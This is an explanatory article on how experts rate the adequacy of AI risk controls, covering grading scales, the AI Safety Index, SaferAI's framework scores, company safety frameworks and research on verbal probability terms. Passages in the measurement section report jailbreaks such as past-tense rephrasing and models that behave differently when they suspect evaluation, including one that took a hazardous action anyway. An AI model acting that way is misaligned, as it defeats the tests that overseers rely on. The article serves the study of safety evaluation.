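# Expert Ratings of Whether AI Risk Controls Are Adequate: Scales, Weighting, Aggregation and Accuracy

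## What is being rated, and why judgement replaces measurement

An expert rating of AI risk controls is a judgement, given on a fixed scale, of how well the measures around an AI system limit the harm it could do. Developers of the most capable models, including Anthropic, publish such ratings of their own products. Outside reviewers sometimes dispute these ratings, and independent organisations grade the developers, as in the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings. The result is usually a word such as "partial", "adequate" or "very low". An engineer certifying a bridge can load a sample of the steel until it breaks, whereas people rating AI risk controls have mostly read documents and test results and decided which category fits best.

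### Controls, objectives and the risk that remains

A *control* is any measure taken to reduce a risk. It may be technical, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a biological weapon, or organisational, such as an audit by outsiders. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) draws on international standards whose slightly wider definition also includes measures that only keep a risk at its current level. A *control objective* is what a control or group of controls should achieve, such as preventing theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Several controls often serve one objective, so a gap in one may matter little if the others work.

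*Effectiveness* is how much a control actually reduces the risk when it operates. Risk managers call the risk before any controls inherent and the risk after them *residual*. If one proportion could express the joint effect of all the controls on a risk, the relation would be simple:

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − effectiveness)

As an invented example, suppose a model without safeguards would have a 2% chance each year of contributing to a specified disaster, and its controls remove three quarters of that risk, leaving a residual risk of 0.5% a year. The controls are *adequate* if that residual risk is low enough. Someone who accepts a risk of 1% a year will call them adequate and someone who accepts only 0.1% will not, even though both agree on every fact about the controls.

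### Four questions inside one grade

An expert grading a misuse filter could be answering any of at least four questions, and the grade alone doesn't show which. Does the filter exist, or is there at least a written commitment to build one? Would its design catch the requests that matter if it ran as intended? Does it run on all the traffic it should cover? Does it reduce the risk enough?

The existence of a control is the easiest thing to establish from outside, since documents show it, and many published criteria check only that. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) awards its top tier for testing when red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), system-level evaluation and pre-deployment assessment are all "in place". In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve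 companies for SaferAI. Among the limitations they list are that they scored the presence of commitments, not their quality, and that documents may not match practice.

A control can exist and still not operate on some of a company's systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one such case, from the risk report that Anthropic published in August. Anthropic had run classifiers against biological-weapons requests since May 2025, but for eleven months they did not run on the platforms through which outside contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the blocking also disabled the logging, so nobody reviewing flagged traffic would have noticed anything missing. Anthropic later ran a model over every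 human turn from the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red teaming, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

An expert asked in January 2026 to rate this control from the public record would have seen a real filter, perhaps a good one, but could not have seen the gap. Anthropic missed it too, and its February report did not cover the feedback platforms at all. The company has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". The apparent absence of harm does not justify the earlier rating, because it depends partly on who happened to be using the platforms and is weak evidence that anything would have stopped a capable attacker who got hired.

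Sufficiency raises a different kind of dispute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026), an independent evaluator that reviewed this part of the report with access to some non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. METR's objection was to the evidence. A risk can be very low even when the published case for saying so is weak, and a one-word rating cannot distinguish between the level of risk and the strength of the case.

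### What can be counted

The most systematic attempt to replace these words with numbers is the *key control indicator* (KCI). *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a measurable signal that serves as a proxy for how effective the mitigations are. Each KCI is paired with a key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill, which tracks how dangerous the model is. Once the risk indicator passes a threshold, the KCI must reach its own threshold, or development stops until it does. In the paper's fictional example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must hold level 3 on a published scale of security against theft to stay within a risk tolerance expressed as $500 million of economic damage and a 1% yearly probability.

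Any two of risk tolerance, risk threshold and control threshold determine the third. In the simplified terms above, the required effectiveness is at least 1 − (tolerance ÷ inherent risk). With a tolerance of 0.5% and an inherent risk of 2%, the controls must remove 75% of the risk. If the next model raises the inherent risk to 10%, they must remove 95%, so controls that were rated adequate can become inadequate without changing.

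Some KCIs are easy to measure. For misuse safeguards, Campos and colleagues suggest a score on a set of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) or the number of jailbroken interactions per month. The UK government reported in December 2025 that the time testers at its AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a model's rules generally, had risen roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

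Weight security is harder to measure. Where no continuous measure is available, Campos and colleagues use security levels and want external parties to audit them, which again requires expert judgement. Assurance against misalignment, meaning positive evidence that a model capable of serious harm will not pursue aims of its own, is even harder to measure. They suggest a possible indicator, the percentage of a network's components that researchers can reverse-engineer faithfully. That percentage could be counted, but nobody knows what percentage would make a model safe. Campos and colleagues noted in early 2025 that no process offering high assurance for large language models had yet been demonstrated. A year later, the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that computer scientists still could not give robust, quantifiable assurance that a system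 will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

Organisational controls are hard to measure for another reason: the facts that can be counted or listed don't reliably show how good the control is. Safety culture consists of norms and attitudes, and the obvious measure is how often staff report problems. But a rise in reports can mean more problems or more candour. Campos and colleagues point out that incentives at each level of management filter out bad news before it reaches the top, so the worst cultures may well show the fewest problems. For independence of oversight, it is easy to list who picks the auditor, who pays and who can block publication. Ziosi and colleagues cite research showing that many audits described as external were hybrids in which the developer held several of these powers. But no formula converts such facts into a measure of independence, and even an auditor with a perfect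 contract may soften a finding to secure the next contract.

### Why measurement fails

The outcomes that matter most are rare, so their rates are hard to measure by observation. If a control has not failed in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate *p* solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The US aviation regulator wants catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and showing this by observation alone would take about three billion hours without one. Aviation engineers can instead model an accident as a chain of smaller failures and estimate the probability of each. Practitioners also have long operating experience with established controls of this sort. For controls on the most capable AI systems, Ziosi and colleagues call the evidence on effectiveness "severely limited", since many of the controls are new and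 some have no sustained record of use.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) shows what a full measurement would require. For each route to harm, it multiplies the number of attacks per year by the probability that an attack succeeds and by the harm per success, then compares the total with AI to the total without it. The conditions under which a company releases a model enter as a multiplier, which is 1 for public access through a company's servers, lower for vetted users, and possibly higher for a model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. This multiplier would capture much of the effectiveness of access controls.

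The team could not get the parameters for its cyber model from data, so every one is its own illustrative estimate. It describes the evidence as weakest for the effectiveness of release conditions. Even the starting figure for harm is uncertain. The team adopts an estimate of $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. For biological risk, the team found the evidence too thin to support any figure, and there is no relevant historical data on loss of control over AI systems. The quantitative models therefore also rely partly on judgement, but it is in their inputs and less visible than in a rating.

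The 3/*n* rule also assumes that future trials will resemble past ones, and attackers work to make them different. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense could get it past safety training. A jailbreak rate covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, makes the same point about red teaming. Its results depend on the testers' skill and imagination, so passing guarantees little about misuse they did not think of. The 40-fold gain in the UK figures is real progress, but every system tested could still be bypassed in some way.

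A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced suspicion of being under evaluation in roughly 9% of transcripts in one alignment test. It is unclear how much this distorts results. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed such suspicion and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and one model in the same benchmark reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation, considered that refusing might be the right answer, and took the hazardous action anyway. Experiments that insert or delete the suspicion have also had mixed results. According to the survey of earlier work in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one group found that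 this changed how often models acted covertly, and another found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The bias may be negligible for some models, but as long as its size is unknown, nobody can convert a rate observed in testing into a rate in use. This problem is worst for controls meant to catch a model concealing its behaviour.

### What a rating adds, and the standard it needs

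Despite these problems, grades have advantages over a written assessment alone. Two experts can both sign a paragraph that calls a company's safeguards promising but immature, even if one would rate them "weak" and the other "adequate". Having to choose a rating exposes that disagreement. Grades also make changes easier to see. Any reader can follow Anthropic's correction from "very low" to "low" because the two terms are ordered, whereas a quiet rewording of three pages would have been harder to notice. It is also easier to tie an action to a category than to a paragraph.

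Kasirzadeh treats company safety levels as an ordered scale for something nobody can observe directly. As with any measuring instrument, those who use such a scale need to establish whether different raters get the same reading (*reliability*) and whether the reading corresponds to the thing itself (*validity*). Ziosi and colleagues warn that a score can compress uncertainty and suggest more precision than the evidence has.

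None of this helps experts judge adequacy unless someone has defined an acceptable level of risk. In aviation, the regulator sets that level. For AI, Campos and colleagues propose explicit limits, such as a maximum 10% chance per year that a language model enables an actor to damage critical infrastructure, and argue that regulators should in principle set them. Without such limits, developers define acceptable risk implicitly through the mitigations they choose. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and that their thresholds often depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. Bengio and colleagues add that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

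Some developers instead use a relative standard and ask how much risk a model adds to a baseline, which may be a competitor's model or their own previous one. Under this standard, each release can pass even as total risk rises. Experts who are asked whether controls are "adequate" without being given a standard have to choose their own, so two experts with identical beliefs about the controls may grade them differently.

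### A worked example

The following fictional case traces ratings from the individual expert to the final verdict. Five experts rate an invented AI company on three control objectives. Objective A is the security of the model weights, Objective B is safeguards against misuse, and Objective C is the detection of misaligned behaviour when the company's own staff use its models. Real practice on Objective C is still changing. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic extending its monitoring to most internal use of its AI agents after incidents in third-party test environments.

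The scale runs 0 absent, 1 weak, 2 partial, 3 adequate, 4 strong.

| Control objective | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Weight security | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| B. Misuse safeguards | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| C. Detection of misaligned behaviour in internal use | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Expert 4 and Expert 5 rated weight security at opposite ends of the scale. They may know different things about the company. They may also have answered different questions, because the scale includes both "absent", which is about whether a control exists, and "adequate", which is about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

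## How current AI safety ratings are produced

Two public safety ratings differ sharply in how much they leave to the individual rater. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gives experts a large file of evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and lets each of them decide what matters most in it. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, rates each company's safety policy on 65 narrow questions and fixes the weight of each question in advance. The companies also judge their own controls, and their judgments determine whether a model goes on sale.

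### The AI Safety Index: evidence

The summer 2026 edition of the Index, its fourth, covers nine companies. The institute chose them by their models' rank on a public leaderboard on 11 April and by whether they were still investing in frontier systems, and it included at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had fallen out of the top ten by then, but the institute kept it for one more edition.

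The institute gathers facts on 37 topics, called indicators, which are grouped into six domains. One indicator, for example, is whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its safeguards. Each reviewer reads the facts under all the indicators in a domain and gives each company one letter grade for the whole domain, rather than grading each indicator. The results for the four highest-ranked companies are as follows.

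| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Overall score | 37 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 |

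Many of the Index's indicators, such as how a company lobbies and whether it has endorsed a statement on superintelligence, are not controls. Those that are controls include whistleblower protection and monitoring a model for misaligned behaviour during internal use, which is close to Objective C in the worked example. Objective A, weight security, has no indicator of its own. The Future of Life Institute explains that companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their weights, so it looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models instead.

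Institute staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from model cards (the technical summaries that companies publish with a model), research papers, policies, benchmark results and news reports. They also emailed the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The staff cannot check what companies report about themselves, so they have to assume it is true.

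They then arranged the evidence in grading sheets with a column for each company. For biological and chemical dangers, the column for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 lists five kinds of test, including red teaming by nine biology experts and two chemistry experts. The columns for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral contain only "Not Mentioned". Each reviewer has to decide how to treat such an entry. In the governance domain, where DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all got an F, some reviewers found little to evaluate at these companies, while others noted that there were also no reports of them retaliating against whistleblowers.

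The sheets also summarise the relevant law. This matters a good deal for Chinese companies, because voluntary commitments are scarcer in China and companies there often treat official technical standards, even drafts, as guides to what regulators expect. The institute offered the legal material as context and told reviewers to rely on their own judgement.

### The AI Safety Index: from letters to a score

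Seven researchers and governance specialists, all Future of Life Institute volunteers, graded the companies. Each graded only the domains closest to their expertise. The grading sheets described the grades in absolute terms so that reviewers would not simply rank the companies against each other. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain.

The letters become numbers on the American university scale, where A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3 and so on down to 0 for F. For each company, the institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domains:

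overall score = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + D₅ + D₆) ÷ 6

Here each D is the mean of the grades the company received in one domain. Averaging the six letter grades in Anthropic's column gives 2.55, not the published 2.66. The likely reason is rounding. The published figures imply that the institute rounds averages down to the next letter grade, so a domain average of 2.6 appears as a C+ (2.3) even though it is much closer to a B- (2.7). Anthropic's overall 2.66 was also rounded down to a C+.

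The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave OpenAI a score of 2.31, a C+. In the next edition, OpenAI scored 2.28 and fell to a C, missing a C+ by 0.02. The institute had added two indicators and one panel member between the editions, and either change could account for a difference that small. The institute's text still gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but its table gives a C, as does Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

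Reviewers choose their own weights within a domain, but averaging the domains gives each one equal weight. The four indicators for existential safety therefore count as much together as the ten for information sharing. If a reviewer weights all the indicators in a domain equally, each existential safety indicator makes up about 4.2% of the total and each information sharing indicator about 1.7%. These percentages follow from the number of indicators the institute put in each domain, and nobody seems to have chosen them.

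Who grades which domain can also change the result. In the worked example, the five ratings of weight security average 2.2. If the organisers had not assigned Expert 5 to that objective, the average would have been 2.75, with no change in the company or in anyone's opinion of it. Readers of the Index cannot check for such effects because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. A domain average of 2.0 may mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave a B+ and half a D-. Confidentiality has a reasonable purpose, since reviewers may be franker about companies whose goodwill they need, but it also prevents readers from seeing how much the reviewers disagree, which ratings are supposed to show.

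Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) ranked below Meta with a D- each, and xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed. The industry scored lowest on existential safety. The panel found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" and placed them above the rest mainly for their research and support of outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for mitigating existential risk "sensible but entirely inadequate".

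Mistral objected to its grade, telling Axios that the Index's approach penalises companies that let customers download their models, since those customers can add whatever safety controls they need. The Index does focus on what developers do, so it doesn't count a control that a bank adds to a downloaded model. But this explains only part of Mistral's score. The company has also published no safety framework and did badly on safety benchmarks, and neither is a result of releasing a model's weights.

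### SaferAI's scoring of safety frameworks

SaferAI rates only a company's safety framework, the policy that explains how the company will identify and manage catastrophic risks. Its first ratings, in 2024, drew on all public documents. It then dropped model cards and research papers because a paper may describe an experiment the company has since abandoned, and because companies that publish a lot would have an advantage. The assessment covers the twelve companies that had published frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

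The 65 criteria come from the risk-management scheme of Campos and colleagues and fall into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and company governance. Risk treatment covers the controls most directly, including security against theft, safeguards against misuse and assurance against misalignment.

Each criterion in SaferAI's ratings has a checklist and a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. One criterion is whether the company defines a risk tolerance, at least in words, for every risk it covers. A company gets 0% if its framework does not mention the matter, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 50% for decent information with important gaps, and 100% only for meeting the criterion to the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because SaferAI thinks more precision is needed to distinguish no mention from a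 bare mention than to distinguish two middling efforts.

SaferAI scores firm commitments higher than phrases like "we may consider". Companies can meet some criteria in different ways, and SaferAI counts whichever scores highest. For example, a company that does little evaluation of its own can still get full marks if it commits to having outsiders do it properly.

The arithmetic is a weighted average within each dimension, followed by a plain average of the four:

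dimension score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where the weights *w* add up to 1 and each *s* is the score on one criterion

For Anthropic, the second step is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4, which gives 34%, the highest score. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and eight of the twelve companies scored 20% or less.

| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | Median of 12 companies | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
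| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 18% | 54% |

For the last column, SaferAI combined the highest scores that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied the best provision of every competitor would get 54%, three times the median. Copying would help most in governance, where at least one company has good provisions on most points but few others have adopted them. In risk analysis and evaluation, it would bring a company only to 39%. Companies should state there how much risk they accept and how well their controls must work. A verdict of "adequate" depends on those statements, but there are few good ones to copy. SaferAI describes its criteria as aspirational and borrowed from industries with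 decades of practice. A low percentage therefore means that a company is far from that ideal, and Anthropic's 34% does not mean that its controls remove 34% of the risk.

One researcher initially scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance, so each criterion started with one person's judgement. Two more researchers then reviewed all the scores for consistency between companies and for sound reasoning, and the team discussed them until little disagreement remained. This process should catch slips, but it doesn't produce independent ratings to compare. SaferAI did publish more than 100,000 words explaining the scores, with quotations from the frameworks, so a reader who disputes a score can find the passage behind it. It also disclosed that it had helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%, to write its framework.

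The two exercises are not independent. For its safety-frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, and the Institute's panel contributed only the grades. If both exercises rate a company's framework highly, their agreement is weaker evidence than if the two groups had worked separately.

SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's main argument for the change was that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. One of the Index's reviewers thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across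 the board".

Anthropic's 34% therefore applies to a policy that is no longer in force. Google DeepMind and Meta issued new frameworks in April 2026, while OpenAI and xAI were still using their 2025 versions when the institute compiled its evidence. The institute lists SaferAI's online ranking as updated in July 2026, so the percentages above are best read as ratings of the 2025 policies.

### Verdicts inside the companies

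A company usually assesses a model's capabilities first, and assesses the controls only if those capabilities make it necessary. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and a lower tier for significant but less severe risks. If a model reaches neither, Google deems the risk acceptable and the framework requires no verdict on the controls, so the decision depends entirely on the judgement about capability. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below the critical level for hacking but above the alert threshold for that level. For chemical and biological weapons, the Index's grading sheets describe the evaluation design as "holistic, expert-led decision-making".

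When a model reaches a critical level, its developers prepare a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risks are now acceptably low. Google DeepMind (2025) says that an "appropriate corporate governance body" reviews this case before general release. For misuse, Google weighs how effective the mitigations are, how widely it will deploy the model, how frequent and severe related events have been, and what other public models can already do. The last factor is a relative standard, so a weak safeguard can be acceptable when equally capable models with few mitigations are already available.

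Google can accept a model's security against theft on more than one ground. The model's weights may have the recommended level of protection, or Google may "otherwise assess" that the protection is adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Google may also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Under these rules, an expert could rate weight security "adequate" even if it is below the recommended level. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

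Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The group can recommend approving deployment, evaluating the model further or strengthening its protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A model that reaches the framework's "High" capability threshold must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold must also have them during development.

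Anthropic's judgement on whether Claude Opus 4.7 could automate AI research shows how much may depend on one person. The company concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for two reasons. Anthropic had seen no sustained doubling in the pace at which capabilities improve, and the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. The second reason was a qualitative judgement by the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, who had talked to employees and watched how research was going. Anthropic also ran task-based tests but did not use them for this decision. Outsiders cannot inspect the officer's evidence, and METR had already found the company's published case on this subject too weak, though daily contact with the researchers may well be better evidence than a benchmark on which the model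 has nearly reached the top score.

Meta has published one of the clearer ratings of *residual* risk. It rates risks as "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical". For chemical and biological weapons, it rated its Muse Spark model "high" without mitigations and "moderate or lower" with them, which is low enough for release. But Meta has disclosed no test scores or other performance thresholds that separate the categories for these weapons, so nobody outside the company can check whether its controls lowered the risk by one category. xAI did not assign its Grok 4.1 model to a risk tier.

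The Index's panel repeatedly raised concerns about who can overrule the experts. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The Institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment against executives' wishes, and the panel noted that Meta's framework gives the board no power over such decisions. The drawback of the recommendation to OpenAI is that a group nobody can overrule is no longer advisory, and somebody then has to hold it to account. A milder remedy would be to publish every override with the reasons for it.

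Timing also affects these verdicts. OpenAI told the institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Objective C covers internal use, but a verdict reached at public release comes after that use has begun. Google requires its misuse mitigations to be sufficient only for external deployment, but for models that could accelerate AI research, it extends the requirement to high-risk internal deployment.

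### What companies must now document

Until recently, companies decided for themselves how much of this reasoning to write down. The European Union's AI Act now regulates developers of general-purpose models, who can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories agree to set "clear and measurable" thresholds of acceptable risk for each systemic risk, meaning each large-scale risk from the most advanced models. They must explain how the thresholds guide their decisions, justify why the approach ensures safety, and leave a margin for uncertainty and for mitigations that fail. They also agree to run state-of-the-art evaluations that others could reproduce. METR (2025) has drafted a template for documenting this reasoning, based mainly on the Code, with separate headings for the decision to accept a risk and for the effectiveness of mitigations.

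California's SB 53 is binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Large frontier developers must publish a framework describing how they define and assess the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent of third-party involvement, and the other steps taken under the framework. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties, and the Illinois law also requires independent audits.

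All this should give outside raters more to read, but it will not make the companies' verdicts comparable, because the companies still choose their own thresholds and define disaster differently. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

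Anthropic uses two standards. Its Frontier Compliance Framework uses figures close to California's, while its Responsible Scaling Policy reserves "catastrophic" for extremes such as threats to human existence. A safeguard could therefore be adequate under one and inadequate under the other.

The public exercises and the companies' own procedures compare as follows.

| Exercise | Who rates | Evidence | Scale | Weights | What outsiders see |
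|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute | Seven outside experts, not all on every domain | Public documents, news, benchmarks and a company survey | Letters from A+ to F, converted to 4.3 to 0 | Reviewers' discretion within a domain; domains equal | Average scores, grading sheets and selected comments; individual grades confidential |
| SaferAI's framework ratings | Two SaferAI researchers, with two more reviewing | Published safety frameworks only | Seven steps from 0 to 100% | Fixed for each of 65 criteria; four dimensions equal | All scores, weights and reasons |
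| Google | Internal assessors, then a corporate governance body | Model evaluations, tests of mitigations and a safety case | Capability level reached or not; residual risk acceptable or not | Factors listed without numerical weights | Framework, model cards and framework reports |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group recommends; leadership decides | Capability evaluations and evidence on safeguards | High or Critical capability; safeguards sufficient or not | No numerical weights | Framework and system cards |
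| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer, in the Opus 4.7 research verdict | Capability trends and observation of internal use | Threshold crossed or not | No numerical weights | Policy, system cards and periodic risk reports |
| Meta | Internal assessors, with outside experts where needed | Evaluations with and without mitigations | Moderate or lower, high, critical | No numerical weights | Framework and a safety report on the model |

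## Categorical scales and what they can carry

SaferAI's percentages and the grade points in the AI Safety Index are both numbers assigned to categories. The categories form an *ordinal scale*, meaning they have an order but no known distances between them. "Adequate" is better than "partial", and "partial" is better than "weak", but nobody can tell from the labels whether moving a control from "weak" to "partial" is as big an improvement as moving it from "partial" to "adequate". An average depends on those distances, so anyone who calculates one has to assume them.

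### The numbers are a choice

The worked example uses the codes 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 for "absent", "weak", "partial", "adequate" and "strong". Any other increasing sequence would preserve the order. These are the mean ratings under three such sequences.

| Codes, from absent to strong | A. Weight security | B. Misuse safeguards | C. Detection of misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
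| 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 0, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

No expert changes a rating between the rows. Yet A and C tie under the usual codes, A leads under the codes that double, and C leads when the biggest step is at the bottom. Both objectives received one "weak" and two "adequate" ratings, and these cancel when we subtract one mean from the other. What remains is:

mean of A − mean of C = [(strong − adequate) − (weak − absent)] ÷ 5

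So A ranks higher whenever the step from "adequate" to "strong" is larger than the step from "absent" to "weak". The codes 0 to 4 make the two steps equal, which is as much an assumption as making them unequal.

Either of the other sequences could be right, because different objectives may need different codes. Dividing the codes 0, 4, 6, 7, 8 by 8 gives effectiveness levels of 0%, 50%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%. These might suit a filter against casual misuse, where even a crude version stops half of the misuse. The codes 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 give 0%, 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100%, which might suit weight security against a government's hackers, who will look for any remaining gap.

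Objective B leads in every row, and it would do so under any rising codes. Sorted from lowest to highest, its ratings are 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, against 0, 1, 3, 3, 4 for A and 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 for C. B is at least as high in every position, so no recoding can put it behind. Organisers could run this check on any pair of averages before announcing a ranking. (The median, which needs only the order, is "adequate" for all three objectives.)

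Published scales also contain such choices. Stelling and colleagues chose SaferAI's uneven steps to match the precision that raters need, but the percentages then go into weighted averages, so the size of each step affects a company's score. Raising one criterion from 25% to 50% adds two and a half times as much to the score as raising an equally weighted one from 0% to 10%. This may be fair, since a bare mention commits a company to very little, but it is a judgement about what commitments are worth, and SaferAI's stated reason concerns precision instead. The Index's letter scale follows a convention designed for grading students, in which the step from F to D- is worth 0.7 and no other step is worth more than 0.4.

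Some rating schemes also multiply the numbers. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) scored how far users can rely on 26 AI benchmarks. They sorted the severity of benchmark failures into four bands, from "marginally degraded" (below 0.25) to "catastrophic" (0.75 to 1), and multiplied severity by likelihood. At the midpoints of the bands, one catastrophic failure counts as much as seven equally likely marginal ones. Some users would surely want a different ratio, because a catastrophic failure can completely and irreversibly destroy a benchmark's usefulness.

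### What people read into the words

Much of the experimental evidence on verbal categories comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives its terms fixed meanings. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, they used a slider to give the probability they thought the writers intended, and the lowest and highest values the writers might have meant. One group saw only the sentences, and another could open the panel's table of meanings at any time. A third group saw the panel's numerical range beside each term,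 and a fourth saw a narrower range.

Among volunteers who saw no numbers in the text, the median reading of both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" was 33%. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70% in a sentence about past temperatures. The table of meanings helped little, since only 6% of the people who could open it gave a range for "very likely" that fit the panel's definition, compared with 3% of those who could not. Printing numbers beside the words reduced the share of best estimates outside the panel's ranges from 53% to 41%.

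Some of the remaining error probably comes from how the sentences were worded. The researchers reworded four sentences to balance the terms, so volunteers had to interpret, for example, a statement that heat waves were "very unlikely" *not* to become more frequent. But the general pattern held up in a later study by Budescu and others, with more than 11,000 volunteers in 24 countries. According to Fordham University, the vast majority of them read "very likely" as around 70%.

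In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested how 924 members of the public interpreted the probability terms that US intelligence agencies use. They measured how much each person's range for a term overlapped with the official range. If someone thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% when people saw only the terms, 39% when they also had a link to a table of meanings, and 66% when the range appeared in brackets after the term. Fewer than half of the people who had the link opened it. Raters may well overlook a rubric in a separate manual too, so organisers should print the description of each category beside every question.

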